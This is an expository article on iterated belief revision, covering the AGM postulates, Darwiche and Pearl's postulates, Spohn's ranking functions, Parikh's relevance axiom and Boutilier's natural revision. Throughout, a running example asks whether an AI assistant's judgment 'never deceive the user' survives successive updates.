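# Iterated Belief Revision and Whether Protected Moral Judgments Stay Protected

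## What does single-step belief revision settle, and what does it leave open?

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it accepts new information, especially information that contradicts something it already believes. The subject took shape in the 1980s from older work by computer scientists, who wanted databases that could absorb updates without becoming inconsistent, and by philosophers, who wanted to know what makes a change of mind rational. *On the logic of theory change*, published in 1985 by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, gave the field its core framework, which is still in use and is called AGM after their initials.

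AGM describes how an agent's beliefs change when it accepts one new sentence. Real agents accept one sentence after another, and for some beliefs the long run matters more than any one step. For example, an AI assistant's designers would want it to hold the judgment "Never deceive the user" as firmly after a thousand updates as it did at the start. Iterated belief revision, the theory of repeated change, addresses whether the judgment will still be there and how hard it will then be to dislodge. That theory starts from what AGM does and does not determine about a single change.

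### Beliefs as sentences

Take an assistant that has views about which standards are correct for it. Three sentences are in play:

- h: never deceive the user
- c: keep the operator's instructions confidential (the operator being the business that deploys the assistant)
- d: answer every question directly

To accept not-c is to hold that confidentiality is not among the correct standards. It does not commit the assistant to leaking anything.

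This set-up takes as a working assumption that a moral judgment is a sentence, true or false, which an agent can come to accept or give up as information arrives. Anyone who thinks moral judgments are commands or expressions of feeling will reject that. The history of the field lends the assumption some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* recounts that Alchourrón and Makinson studied changes in legal codes before they turned to beliefs, and that AGM came partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms. But the same entry reports that authors who later applied the model to norms had to modify it a good deal. Governatori and Rotolo, for instance, had to add an explicit representation of time to their model of legislation before it could handle retroactive laws.

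A *belief set* contains all the sentences an agent accepts, together with everything that follows from them logically. No actual agent draws every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, which is usually more than it has thought of.

K is the belief set, α is the new sentence, and K ∗ α is the belief set after revision by α. K + α is the result of adding α to K and drawing the consequences, without removing anything. AGM imposes eight postulates on revision. The names below are the ones Huber uses in *Ranking Theory*.

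| Postulate | Formally | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ α contains all its own consequences | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | α ∈ K ∗ α | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ α ⊆ K + α | Revision creates no beliefs that plain addition would not create |
| Preservation | If ¬α ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ α | If the input contradicts nothing, the agent loses nothing |
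| Congruence | If α and β are equivalent, K ∗ α = K ∗ β | Content matters and wording does not |
| Consistency | If α is consistent, so is K ∗ α | A coherent input never leaves the agent incoherent |
| Conjunction 1 | K ∗ (α ∧ β) ⊆ (K ∗ α) + β | Learning "α and β" yields nothing beyond learning α and then adding β |
| Conjunction 2 | If ¬β ∉ K ∗ α, then (K ∗ α) + β ⊆ K ∗ (α ∧ β) | It yields everything that those two steps yield, provided β fits with what the agent believes after learning α |

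Success matters most for a protected moral judgment, because it admits no exceptions. If the input is "deceiving the user is sometimes fine", an agent that obeys Success believes it afterwards, and Consistency then requires the agent to drop h. In AGM, therefore, no moral judgment can withstand every possible input. The Stanford entry calls Success the most controversial of the basic postulates, since an agent may reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. In Makinson's *screened revision*, by contrast, the agent rejects any input that conflicts with its core beliefs. Most work on repeated revision still keeps Success, so it can protect a judgment only against inputs that do not themselves contradict it.

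The usual rationale for the remaining postulates is *minimal change*, the principle that an agent should give up no more than the new information forces it to. Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* shows why this alone does not keep h safe when the input is about something else. Only Inclusion and Preservation can be read as demands for minimal change, and neither constrains the revision in the case that matters, where the input contradicts K. Preservation does not apply there, and Inclusion is trivially satisfied because K + α is inconsistent and so contains every sentence. The postulates even allow an agent to respond to a contradiction by forgetting everything except the input and its consequences, which Rott calls amnesic revision.

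Comparing the sets of changed beliefs does not help either. Suppose the assistant believes h, not-c and not-d, and then accepts c. It could end up believing h, c and not-d, or not-h, c and not-d. The second outcome looks like the larger change because it gives up honesty for no reason, but it keeps an old belief that the first one loses, namely "if c is correct, then h is not". The assistant held that conditional only because it rejected c, which in classical logic makes any "if c" sentence true. Neither set of changes therefore contains the other, and Rott proves that this holds for any two candidate outcomes whenever the input contradicts the old beliefs. A general reluctance to change beliefs therefore cannot by itself explain why the assistant would keep h after accepting c.

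### Worlds and the plausibility ordering

Revision also requires a ranking of beliefs by priority, which the beliefs alone do not determine. In an example from the Stanford entry, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will back the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When both learn that the party will not back it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her to vote against it. Their belief sets were identical, but they revised them differently because they gave priority to different beliefs.

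Possible worlds are a convenient way to represent such priorities. A *world* assigns true or false to every basic sentence. The sentences h, c and d give eight worlds, each of which is one way the correct standards might be. A *plausibility ordering* ranks all the worlds, with the most plausible at the bottom and ties allowed. The agent believes whatever is true in every bottom world. The technical term for such an ordering is a *total preorder*, meaning that any two worlds are comparable and the comparisons are transitive. The idea comes from David Lewis's 1973 work on counterfactuals. Adam Grove applied it to belief revision in 1988, picturing the ordering as concentric spheres around the worlds the agent considers possible.

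In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved the result that ties the ordering to the postulates. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, gives a recent statement of it. For a language with finitely many basic sentences, a revision function satisfies all eight postulates exactly when every belief set K has a plausibility ordering, with the K-worlds at the bottom, such that

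[K ∗ α] = min([α], ≤)

where [α] is the set of worlds in which α is true and min picks out the most plausible of them. To revise by α, then, find the lowest level that contains any α-world. The new beliefs are the sentences true in all the α-worlds on that level. An agent that follows this recipe obeys AGM, and an agent that obeys AGM behaves as though it followed the recipe, whatever actually goes on inside it.

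Here is an ordering for the assistant.

| Level | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | h, not-c, not-d |
| 1 | h, c, not-d; and h, not-c, d |
| 2 | not-h, c, d |
| 3 (least plausible) | h, c, d; and the three worlds with not-h and at most one of c and d |

The world with all three standards is at the very top, above a world in which honesty fails, because the standards can conflict in practice. Suppose a user asks what the operator's instructions are. Confidentiality forbids revealing them, directness forbids declining to answer, and h forbids a false reply, which is the only direct reply that reveals nothing. If c and d were both correct standards, an absolute ban on deception could hardly be correct as well, so the assistant finds "not-h, c, d" easier to believe than "h, c, d". With only one of c and d, there is no conflict. A confidential assistant that need not answer everything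 can decline, and a direct one with no secrets can tell the truth. In the other three worlds on level 3, honesty fails without any conflict to explain it.

The levels are stipulated. AGM requires an agent to have some ordering but does not supply one. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) count among the framework's practical weaknesses its limited guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts. This is surely harder for moral judgments, since people disagree about what would count as evidence that one set of standards is more plausible than another. What follows takes the ordering as given.

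At the start the assistant believes h, not-c and not-d. If it revises by c, it comes to believe h, c and not-d, because no world on level 0 satisfies c and the only world on level 1 that does is "h, c, not-d". If it instead revises the original state by d, the lowest d-world is "h, not-c, d", so it comes to believe h, not-c and d. In both cases it still believes h, the honesty judgment.

From here on, a judgment is *protected against an update* if the agent still believes it after revising by that update. The judgment's *protection set* in a given state contains all the updates against which it is protected. So the protection set of h contains both c and d, but not their conjunction. If the assistant learns "c and d" as a single piece of information, the lowest world that fits is on level 2, where honesty is false.

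Eight worlds allow 255 consistent inputs with different content, one for each non-empty set of worlds, and the protection set contains the 225 that h survives. Of these, 224 are true in some world on level 0 or level 1, where h always holds. The last is "h and c and d", which itself asserts h. Of the 30 inputs that dislodge h, 23 make the assistant believe not-h and seven leave it undecided. By this measure h is well protected, but the count weights all inputs equally, and an assistant in use might meet "c and d", one of the 30, far more often than most other inputs.

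### Entrenchment

Calling a judgment "deeply held" suggests a property of the judgment itself. The formal counterpart is *epistemic entrenchment*, which Gärdenfors and Makinson introduced in 1988 as a ranking of sentences by how hard they are to give up. Their guiding idea was that revision removes the least entrenched beliefs. The Stanford entry explains the ranking mainly by a belief's usefulness in inquiry, so that laws of nature outrank single facts. *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision* (Lindström and Rabinowicz 1991) instead describes entrenchment as the agent's determination to keep a belief in the face of new information. This second reading suits moral judgments better, since people don't usually hold on to a judgment about honesty because it helps explain things.

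Gärdenfors and Makinson require five things of the ranking. It must be transitive. If one sentence implies another, the implied sentence must be at least as entrenched, because an agent cannot give up the consequence and keep what implies it. A conjunction must be at least as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct, since giving up "a and b" means giving up a or b. Sentences the agent does not believe must rank at the bottom. Only logical truths may rank at the top, so every moral judgment, however firm, ranks below them and could be removed by some input.

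The plausibility ordering determines which beliefs are more entrenched, and Aravanis, Peppas and Williams state the exact condition in *Epistemic-entrenchment Characterization of Parikh’s Axiom*. To compare two beliefs, find the most plausible world in which each is false. The belief whose world is less plausible is more entrenched. In the example, the most plausible world where h (honesty) is false is on level 2, while those for not-c and not-d are on level 1, so h is more entrenched than either. The belief "If c and d are both correct, then h is not" is more entrenched than h, because it is false only in the world with all three standards, on level 3. The assistant is therefore surer that the standards conflict than that honesty is right.

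High entrenchment does not guarantee that a belief survives revision. Rott proves that when two beliefs together rule out the input, but neither does so alone, an AGM agent may drop the more entrenched belief and keep the other. The assistant does this when it learns "c and d". It starts out believing that if h is correct, then neither c nor d is. That belief is already false on level 1, so it is less entrenched than h. Together with h, it rules out "c and d". After the revision, the assistant has dropped h and kept the weaker belief, because an "if h" sentence is trivially true once h is false.

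The judgment h survives an input α exactly when the best (most plausible) world with α and not-h is less plausible than the best world with α. For c, these worlds are at levels 2 and 1 respectively, so the agent keeps the honesty judgment. For "c and d", both are at level 2, so the agent gives it up. A judgment more entrenched than not-α always survives α, because the best α-world is then more plausible than every world in which the judgment fails. Otherwise, how firmly the agent holds h overall matters less than how it ranks h on the supposition that α is true.

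### After the first step

The ordering determines the result of any single revision, but AGM only partly determines the new ordering that follows. After the assistant accepts c, it believes h, c and not-d, so "h, c, not-d" is the only world at the most plausible level of its new ordering. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, observe that AGM fixes the most plausible worlds and places no restriction on the rest. The other seven worlds can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, and AGM permits all of them.

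Suppose two assistants began with the ordering above and have both accepted c. They now hold the same beliefs about the three standards, but they differ in which world is next most plausible. For the first it is "h, not-c, not-d", and for the second it is "not-h, not-c, not-d". The operator then announces that its instructions are no longer secret, and both assistants accept not-c. The first returns to its original beliefs, including h. The second now believes that deceiving the user can be acceptable, so it has lost h after learning not-c, which it had believed at the outset. Neither of its revisions violated an AGM postulate.

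Booth and Meyer describe an agent who believes only "p or q" and then learns p in one version of the case and "not not-p" in the other. These inputs are equivalent, so Congruence ensures that the agent ends up with the same beliefs in both versions. The rest of the ordering may still differ, so if the agent later learns not-p, it may conclude q in one version and not-q in the other. Booth and Meyer propose a stronger postulate under which equivalent inputs must also produce the same ordering, and they note that all the well-known rules for repeated revision already satisfy it.

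The original AGM postulates can be read as making revision a function of the belief set alone, so that two agents with the same beliefs must respond alike to the same input. This would close the gap, but it would make Abe and Bob impossible, and no two agents could hold the same moral judgments with different firmness. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl argued in 1997 that the requirement is too strong. In their account, revision acts on an *epistemic state*, which is the belief set together with whatever determines how it will change, in this case the plausibility ordering. Revision must then produce a new ordering as well as new beliefs. Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates that limit how the ordering of worlds may change, and these rule out the second assistant.

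## What do the Darwiche–Pearl postulates require of repeated revision?

If the assistant that lost h had obeyed Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates, usually written C1 to C4, learning c and then not-c would have returned it to its original beliefs. The postulates also rule out several similar kinds of erratic behaviour, but only if revision acts on more than belief sets.

### Why revision acts on epistemic states

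Darwiche and Pearl first published the postulates in 1994 as a supplement to AGM, with revision still turning one belief set into another. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, proved that this combination is inconsistent. The inconsistency comes from C2, which requires that if a second update contradicts the first, the agent ends up with the beliefs that the second alone would have produced. In their proof, an agent accepts a logical contradiction and then a tautology. After the contradiction, every agent believes everything, so all agents have the same belief set and must end up with the same beliefs after the tautology. But C2 requires each agent to return to its own original beliefs, as if the contradiction had never arrived. Both requirements can hold only if all consistent agents had the same beliefs to begin with.

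Ordinary updates cause the same problem as contradictions. Suppose two assistants both believe not-d and have no view on c. The first believes h whether or not c is correct. The second believes h if c is correct and not-h if it isn't. Both accept c, so both now believe exactly h, c and not-d. Then both accept not-c. C2 requires the first to believe h and the second to believe not-h, as they would have if they had never accepted c. But if the response depends only on the belief set, both must end up with the same beliefs.

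This is why Darwiche and Pearl moved to epistemic states in 1997. Friedman and Halpern conclude in *Belief Revision* that the postulates clash with AGM for belief sets but are consistent with it for epistemic states. Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas instead proposed keeping belief sets and letting the revision function change after each update. In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher (2006) find that technically confusing because it resembles an algorithm that rewrites itself every time it runs. Both approaches need something other than the current beliefs to carry information from one revision to the next.

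### The four postulates

Let E be an epistemic state, B(E) its belief set, and E ∗ α the state that results from revising E by α. The agent accepts α and then β. In the right-hand column, w and v are worlds, ≤ is the ordering before the agent accepts α, and ≤′ is the ordering just afterwards. Lower worlds are more plausible.

| | What the agent believes after α and then β | What happens to the ordering when it accepts α |
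|---|---|---|
| C1, CR1 | If β entails α, then B(E ∗ α ∗ β) = B(E ∗ β) | If α is true in both w and v, then w ≤′ v exactly when w ≤ v |
| C2, CR2 | If β entails ¬α, then B(E ∗ α ∗ β) = B(E ∗ β) | If α is false in both w and v, then w ≤′ v exactly when w ≤ v |
| C3, CR3 | If α ∈ B(E ∗ β), then α ∈ B(E ∗ α ∗ β) | If α is true in w and false in v, and w < v, then w <′ v |
| C4, CR4 | If ¬α ∉ B(E ∗ β), then ¬α ∉ B(E ∗ α ∗ β) | If α is true in w and false in v, and w ≤ v, then w ≤′ v |

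C1 applies when the second update is more specific than the first. If you hear that a neighbour has a dog and then that she has a poodle, you should end up believing what you would have believed if you had heard only about the poodle.

C2 covers corrections. Suppose a clinic says that your appointment is on Tuesday, then says that it is on Wednesday and not on Tuesday. C2 requires you to end up with the same beliefs as if you had received only the second message.

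C3 requires that accepting α not stop a later update from supporting α. If news of rain would convince you that the pitch is wet, it should still do so after someone has told you that the pitch is wet.

Under C4, accepting α must not help later evidence defeat it. Suppose that learning it is Sunday would leave you unsure whether the bakery is open. If the baker has already told you the bakery is open, learning that it is Sunday should not convince you that the bakery is closed.

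The conditions on worlds can be pictured by sorting the worlds into two columns, one where α is true and one where it is false. When the agent accepts α, each column keeps its internal order, and no world in the α column becomes less plausible relative to a world in the other. Booth and Meyer describe the α-worlds as sliding downwards relative to the rest, where lower means more plausible.

Darwiche and Pearl proved that, given the AGM postulates for epistemic states, each of C1 to C4 is equivalent to its partner. The key step is to choose β so that it tests a single comparison. Take two worlds in which α is true, and let β be a sentence true only in those two. The agent's beliefs after revising by β show which of the two it finds more plausible. Since β entails α, C1 requires those beliefs to be the same whether or not the agent revised by α first, so revising by α cannot have changed the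 order of the two worlds.

CR2 rules out the assistant that lost h. That assistant's original ordering had "h, not-c, not-d" at level 0 and "not-h, not-c, not-d" at level 3. Both are not-c worlds, so under CR2 accepting c could not reverse their order.

None of the four conditions follows from the other three. For each condition, the computer formalisation *Darwiche & Pearl (1997): On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* contains a small example in which only that condition fails. C2 matters most for keeping old beliefs. Jin and Thielscher show that amnesic revision, which keeps only the new input when that input is surprising, satisfies C1, C3 and C4 but violates C2.

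### Darwiche and Pearl's own operator

Darwiche and Pearl showed that the postulates are consistent by supplying an operator that satisfies them all, using numbers in place of levels. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had proposed in 1988 that each world be given a *rank*, a number that measures how surprising it would be if that world were actual. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a sentence, κ(α), is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is true. An agent believes α with *firmness* n if the most plausible world in which α is false has rank n, and n is at least 1. Firmness is a numerical version of entrenchment.

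When the agent accepts α, each world w gets a new rank:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(α) if α is true in w

κ′(w) = κ(w) + 1 if α is false in w

The subtraction lowers the best α-worlds to rank 0, and the addition leaves no non-α-world at that rank. Within each group, all worlds move by the same amount, so their order is preserved, as CR1 and CR2 require. CR3 and CR4 hold because α-worlds never rise in rank and non-α-worlds never fall.

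Here is the assistant's ordering before and after it accepts c, with the levels serving as ranks. The rank of c is 1.

| World | Rank before | Rank after c |
|---|---|---|
| h, not-c, not-d | 0 | 1 |
| h, c, not-d | 1 | 0 |
| h, not-c, d | 1 | 2 |
| not-h, c, d | 2 | 1 |
| h, c, d | 3 | 2 |
| not-h, c, not-d | 3 | 2 |
| not-h, not-c, d | 3 | 4 |
| not-h, not-c, not-d | 3 | 4 |

The assistant still believes h, but its firmness has dropped from 2 to 1, and d would now dislodge it.

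The operator's earlier 1994 version, as Friedman and Halpern present it, differs in making no change when the agent already believes the input. Under the formula above, the agent comes to believe the input one degree more firmly, so ten re-assertions of h would raise its firmness from 2 to 12. Jin and Thielscher generalise the formula by replacing the 1 with any positive number, which stands for the strength of the evidence. They defend adding up firmness this way when several independent sources report the same thing, but it is harder to defend when one source repeats a moral judgment ten times.

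Friedman and Halpern also ask why a newly accepted sentence should get the lowest possible firmness, and they call some of the assumptions behind the operator ad hoc. The postulates don't require the firmness to be that low.

### What the postulates guarantee for a protected judgment

Suppose the agent accepts α and then β. If β entails or contradicts α, C1 or C2 applies, and h survives both updates exactly when it would have survived β alone. An assistant that accepts d and then not-d therefore returns to its original beliefs, including h. One that accepts c and then "c and d" loses h, because "c and d" alone would have removed it and accepting c first does not prevent this. Both postulates cover only consecutive updates, so if another update comes between d and not-d, C2 no longer guarantees that d has no lasting effect.

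*A note on Darwiche and Pearl* (Lehmann 1998) extends the first of these results. If accepting β alone would lead the agent to believe α, then C1 and C3 together imply that accepting α first makes no difference, even where β does not logically entail α.

For the remaining cases, Booth and Chandler (2017), in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, give a useful restatement of all four postulates. What the agent believes after α and then β depends on what has become of α:

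- If it still believes α, it believes what "α and β" would have produced from the original state.
- If it now rejects α, it believes what β alone would have produced.
- If it is undecided about α, it believes only what those two outcomes have in common.

So h survives in all three cases if it is protected at the outset against both β and "α and β", and is lost in all three if it is protected against neither. The postulates can leave open whether h survives only when it is protected against just one of them.

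This leads to a guarantee for sequences of any length. Suppose a group of updates contains the conjunction of any two of its members that are consistent with each other. If h is initially protected against every update in the group, it stays protected against all of them, however many the agent accepts and in whatever order. To see why, suppose the agent accepts one member, α, and then another, β. If the two are consistent, the agent will end up with the beliefs it would have had after accepting only β, those it would have had after accepting only "α and β", or just the beliefs common to both cases. All of these include h. If α and β contradict each other, C2 requires the agent's beliefs after β to be the same as if it had never accepted α, so it still believes h. Accepting α therefore leaves h protected against the whole group, and the same reasoning applies to each later update.

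The condition about conjunctions is demanding. An assistant's designers might test h against a thousand updates one at a time and find that it survives each of them, without learning whether it survives them in combination. The AGM postulate Conjunction 2 gives a partial shortcut for two updates. If h is protected against α and β separately, and accepting one of them would not make the agent reject the other, then h is also protected against "α and β". If accepting either update would make the agent reject the other, h can survive both separately and still be lost when they are combined.

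In the assistant's case, c and d are such a pair, since each leads it to reject the other. Suppose it accepts c and then d. Whether it keeps h depends on how its ordering after c ranks two worlds, "h, not-c, d" and "not-h, c, d". The first was originally more plausible. CR1 and CR2 don't apply to a pair made up of a c-world and a not-c-world. CR3 and CR4 do, but they only preserve a lead or a tie that the c-world already had, and here it had neither. The postulates therefore allow the second world either to overtake the first or to stay behind it.

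AGM allows 47,293 orderings after the assistant accepts c, and C1 to C4 rule out all but 18. If the assistant then accepts d, it keeps h under two of these, becomes undecided about h under two, and believes not-h under the other 14. Although these counts are not probabilities, they show that the postulates rule out most orderings without determining whether the assistant keeps h.

### Objections about sources

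According to Jin and Thielscher, almost everyone accepts C1, and most of the dispute is about C2. They discuss a counterexample by Konieczny and Pino Pérez, in which you know nothing about an electric circuit and then learn that its adder and multiplier both work. Later you learn that the adder does not work. This contradicts "both work", so C2 requires you to have the beliefs you would have had if you had learned only that the adder does not work. You therefore no longer believe that the multiplier works, even though nothing has cast doubt on it.

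A moral judgment could disappear in the same way. If an agent with no view on honesty accepts "h and c" as a single update and then learns not-c, C2 requires it to give up h as well.

Robert Stalnaker's counterexamples to C1 and C2, in *Iterated belief revision* (2009), depend on information about sources. The circuit example changes, for instance, if separate technicians tested the two parts, since one technician's mistake tells you little about the other's work. Information about sources can also be a problem for C1. Suppose a new employee says that the safe contains jewellery, and the manager then says that it contains a pearl necklace. The manager's statement entails the employee's, so by C1 the employee's statement makes no difference to what you end up believing. But you have also learned that the employee knows what is in the safe, which may be a reason to believe other things she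 has told you.

One reply is to describe the updates more carefully. Friedman and Halpern recommend this for unreliable sensors, treating the reading as the observation and representing the state of the world separately. The first update then becomes "the employee says that the safe contains jewellery". The manager's statement does not entail that the employee said this, so C1 no longer applies and the example does not violate it. However, the agent now needs beliefs about who said what and how far to trust each speaker.

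A simpler remedy in the circuit case is to revise by the two reports separately, so that the news about the adder contradicts only one of them. C1 to C4 still don't require the agent to keep believing the other, but the later postulate of Independence does.

Jin and Thielscher also defend C2 directly. If accepting α doesn't change the order of the α-worlds, they see no reason for it to change the order of the others. This argument is persuasive when α is a single claim, but less so when α is a conjunction, because learning that two parts both work is also some evidence that one still works if the other has failed. Anyone trying to instil a moral judgment would therefore do better to assert it on its own, so that it isn't lost when a claim bundled with it is rejected.

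### Is a plausibility ordering enough?

Booth and Chandler's main argument is against the assumption, which many researchers have added to C1 to C4, that an agent's responses to single updates determine its responses to a series. In their example, Sam and Pam are invited to a party so far out of town that you expect neither to go. If you learned that one was going, you would still expect the other to stay at home, and if you learned that at least one was going, you could not say which.

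All this is true in two versions of the story. In one, Sam and Pam have never met. In the other, you firmly believe that they dislike each other and avoid the same parties. You learn that Pam is going, and later that Sam is. If they have never met, you conclude that both will be there. If they dislike each other, you may reasonably decide that Pam has changed her plans. You would have responded the same way in both versions to any single update about who is going, so those responses cannot determine what you believe after two updates.

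A defender could say that the ordering would capture the difference if its worlds also specified whether the two guests get on. Booth and Chandler reply that an agent whose vocabulary covers only the two guests could still regard one's attendance as evidence against the other's, or as irrelevant to it. They conclude that an epistemic state must contain more than an ordering of worlds.

Spohn's ranks record how far apart worlds are, which an ordering leaves out. If "not-h, c, d" moves from rank 2 to rank 4 in the assistant's original state, and the four worlds above it move from 3 to 5, the ordering and the protection set of h stay the same. But when the assistant accepts c, Darwiche and Pearl's operator now puts "not-h, c, d" at rank 3 and "h, not-c, d" at rank 2, so h survives a later update by d. With the original ranks it did not. Two assistants can therefore protect h against exactly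 the same updates at first, but protect it against different updates after both accept c.

Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022), in *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl's Epistemic States*, confirm that orderings cannot represent every way of satisfying the postulates. They show that ranks can, provided that the agent could have reached each of its states from an initial "empty" one through finitely many revisions. Orderings are still enough for natural, lexicographic and restrained revision, because each of these rules computes the new ordering from only the old one and the input.

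### Updates on unrelated subjects

Most of what an assistant learns has nothing to do with honesty. In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed an axiom for such cases. If an agent's beliefs divide into two parts that share no vocabulary, and an update uses only the vocabulary of one part, the axiom requires the other part to stay unchanged.

Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki (2008), in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, proved that Parikh's axiom is inconsistent with each of C1 to C4, using an example with three basic sentences. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, extended the proof to languages with any finite number of basic sentences and to every belief set that divides in this way. Their strongest result is that, whatever ordering such an agent starts with, there is some update for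 which no revision can satisfy C2 while respecting the axiom both before and after.

The conflict arises because Parikh's axiom ties plausibility to the agent's current beliefs. A world that departs from those beliefs on two unrelated points must be less plausible than one that departs on only one of those points. When the beliefs change, the agent has to reorder the worlds by plausibility to fit the new beliefs, and CR1 and CR2 forbid much of that reordering.

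C2 can make an assistant reverse a moral judgment after learning something unrelated. Suppose an assistant rejects h, a judgment about honesty, and believes that the operator's office is in Leeds. It treats the two subjects as unrelated, as Parikh's axiom requires. It then accepts "h is correct and the office is in Leeds" as a single update, and later learns that the office is not in Leeds. This contradicts the previous update, so C2 requires the assistant to believe what it would have believed if it had learned only about the office, and it goes back to rejecting h. Under Parikh's axiom, news about the office should not affect the assistant's view of honesty. Most people would side with Parikh here. As in the circuit example, the problem arises because the assistant accepted the judgment together with another claim in one update.

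In other cases Parikh's axiom is too strong. The assistant in the running example believes h, not-c and not-d, which share no vocabulary, so the axiom requires h to survive an update by "c and d". But the axiom does not take account of the conflict between these standards, because it depends on shared vocabulary in the belief set and the conflict appears only in the assistant's plausibility ordering. Aravanis and colleagues consider both relevance and repeated revision indispensable to a full theory and leave open how to reconcile them.

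The conflict has only a limited effect on a judgment that the agent already holds. Suppose h is initially protected against every consistent update about the office. Any consistent conjunction of such updates is also about the office, so the guarantee for sequences applies, and no series of updates about the office alone, however long, can make the agent give up h. The guarantee no longer holds once the agent accepts an update that mentions both honesty and the office.

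## What does natural revision do to older and newer commitments?

After the assistant accepts c, the Darwiche–Pearl postulates still allow 18 orderings, and whether it will keep h if it then accepts d depends on which ordering it has. A complete rule for repeated revision has to select one. The most conservative rule that satisfies the postulates is *natural revision*, under which the agent changes its ordering only where AGM requires it. Craig Boutilier worked out and named the rule in *Sequences of Revisions* (1992) and developed it further in *Revision Sequences and Nested Conditionals* (1993) and *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs* (1995). Booth and Meyer find the idea already in Spohn's work of 1988, although Spohn's method shifts all the worlds that fit the new information, not just the best of them.

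### The rule

To revise by α, the agent takes the most plausible worlds in which α is true and moves them to the bottom of the ordering. The other worlds keep their relative order. Formally, if neither w nor v is among the most plausible α-worlds, then w ≤′ v exactly when w ≤ v.

In the assistant's original ordering, the best c-world is "h, c, not-d", which is on level 1. When the assistant accepts c, that world moves to the bottom and nothing else changes.

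| Level | Worlds after natural revision by c |
|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | h, c, not-d |
| 1 | h, not-c, not-d |
| 2 | h, not-c, d |
| 3 | not-h, c, d |
| 4 (least plausible) | h, c, d; and the three worlds with not-h and at most one of c and d |

Only two of the 28 pairs formed by the eight worlds change their relative ranking. "h, c, not-d" used to be less plausible than "h, not-c, not-d" and tied with "h, not-c, d", and it is now more plausible than both. AGM requires both changes because it requires "h, c, not-d" to be the single most plausible world. Darwiche and Pearl's own operator changes ten pairs.

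If the assistant now accepts d, the lowest d-world is "h, not-c, d", so it keeps h, which it would have lost at this point under Darwiche and Pearl's operator. But it gives up c, which it had only just accepted. If it accepts d first and c second, it keeps h and gives up d. Under natural revision, the honesty judgment h still survives 225 of the 255 possible inputs, and no series of updates that h survives can reduce that number, as a later section proves.

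### Why the previous input disappears

The postulate that characterises natural revision goes by the label CB:

If ¬β ∈ B(E ∗ α), then B(E ∗ α ∗ β) = B(E ∗ β).

Suppose the agent accepts α and then receives an input β that contradicts its beliefs. It ends up believing what it would have believed if α had never arrived. This is because the first revision moves only the worlds that are now at the bottom, and β is false in all of them. The best β-world is therefore among the remaining worlds, and accepting α did not change their order.

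C2 requires the agent to disregard α when β contradicts α. CB also requires this when β contradicts any other belief the agent holds at the time, even one that has nothing to do with α.

Boutilier wanted so little change because he thought conditional beliefs should be protected from needless loss, as AGM already protects ordinary beliefs. An agent believes "if β, then γ" when revising by β would lead it to believe γ, a criterion known as the Ramsey test. Under natural revision, if β contradicts the agent's new beliefs, every conditional that begins "if β" stays the same. For example, the assistant believed at the outset that if d is correct, then h is correct and c is not, and it still believes this after accepting c. If β is consistent with the new beliefs, AGM determines what those conditionals must be. No rule that obeys AGM can therefore preserve more conditionals than natural revision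 does.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, also wanted to preserve conditional beliefs, and they proposed their postulates because AGM alone does not. They disagreed with Boutilier about how many conditionals to preserve. If an agent has just accepted c but keeps its old conditional "if d, then not-c", it has in effect committed to dropping c as soon as it learns d.

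Under natural revision, the agent tends to lose what it has learned recently. Of the 255 possible inputs, 127 contradict what the assistant believes after accepting c. The judgment h survives 97 of these and c survives 19. By CB, those 19 are exactly the inputs that would have made the assistant believe c even if it had not accepted c earlier.

Re-asserting h while the agent believes it has no effect under natural revision, because, as Boutilier notes, revising by something the agent already believes leaves the ordering unchanged. Under Darwiche and Pearl's operator, re-asserting h makes it firmer.

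Over a longer series of updates, the agent discards its newest information first. Suppose it accepts several updates, each consistent with what it believes at the time, and then receives one that is not. Boutilier shows that the agent returns to the latest point in the series at which the new input would have been consistent with its beliefs, and drops everything it learned after that point. It can return because each update leaves behind a layer of worlds. The agent doesn't consider how important an update is, so it drops an update about honesty before one about office hours if the update about honesty came later.

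### The red bird

Darwiche and Pearl attacked CB with an example that Booth and Meyer retell. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An observer sees a strange animal in the distance. It looks like a bird, so she believes that it is one. She has no view about its colour, and she would still have none if she learned that it was not a bird.
2. The animal comes closer and she sees clearly that it is red. She now believes that it is a red bird.
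3. An expert examines the animal and concludes that it is not a bird. This contradicts what she believes, so CB applies.
4. By CB, she must now believe what she would have believed on hearing the expert without ever having seen the colour. She therefore has no view about whether the animal is red.
5. But she saw that it was red, and the expert has said nothing to cast doubt on that. She should still believe it.

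At first, the red-bird and non-red-bird worlds tie at the bottom of the ordering, and the two non-bird worlds tie above them. Seeing the colour moves the red-bird world below the non-red-bird world but leaves the two non-bird worlds tied. When the expert rules out birds, only those tied worlds remain, so the observer loses the belief about colour.

A defender of CB can hardly dispute the logic, so the argument depends on the claim that the agent should keep believing the animal is red. Booth and Meyer support this claim with a general principle, the postulate of Independence, which natural revision violates. The expert's news alone would not have ruled out that the animal is red, so it should not remove that belief when it arrives second.

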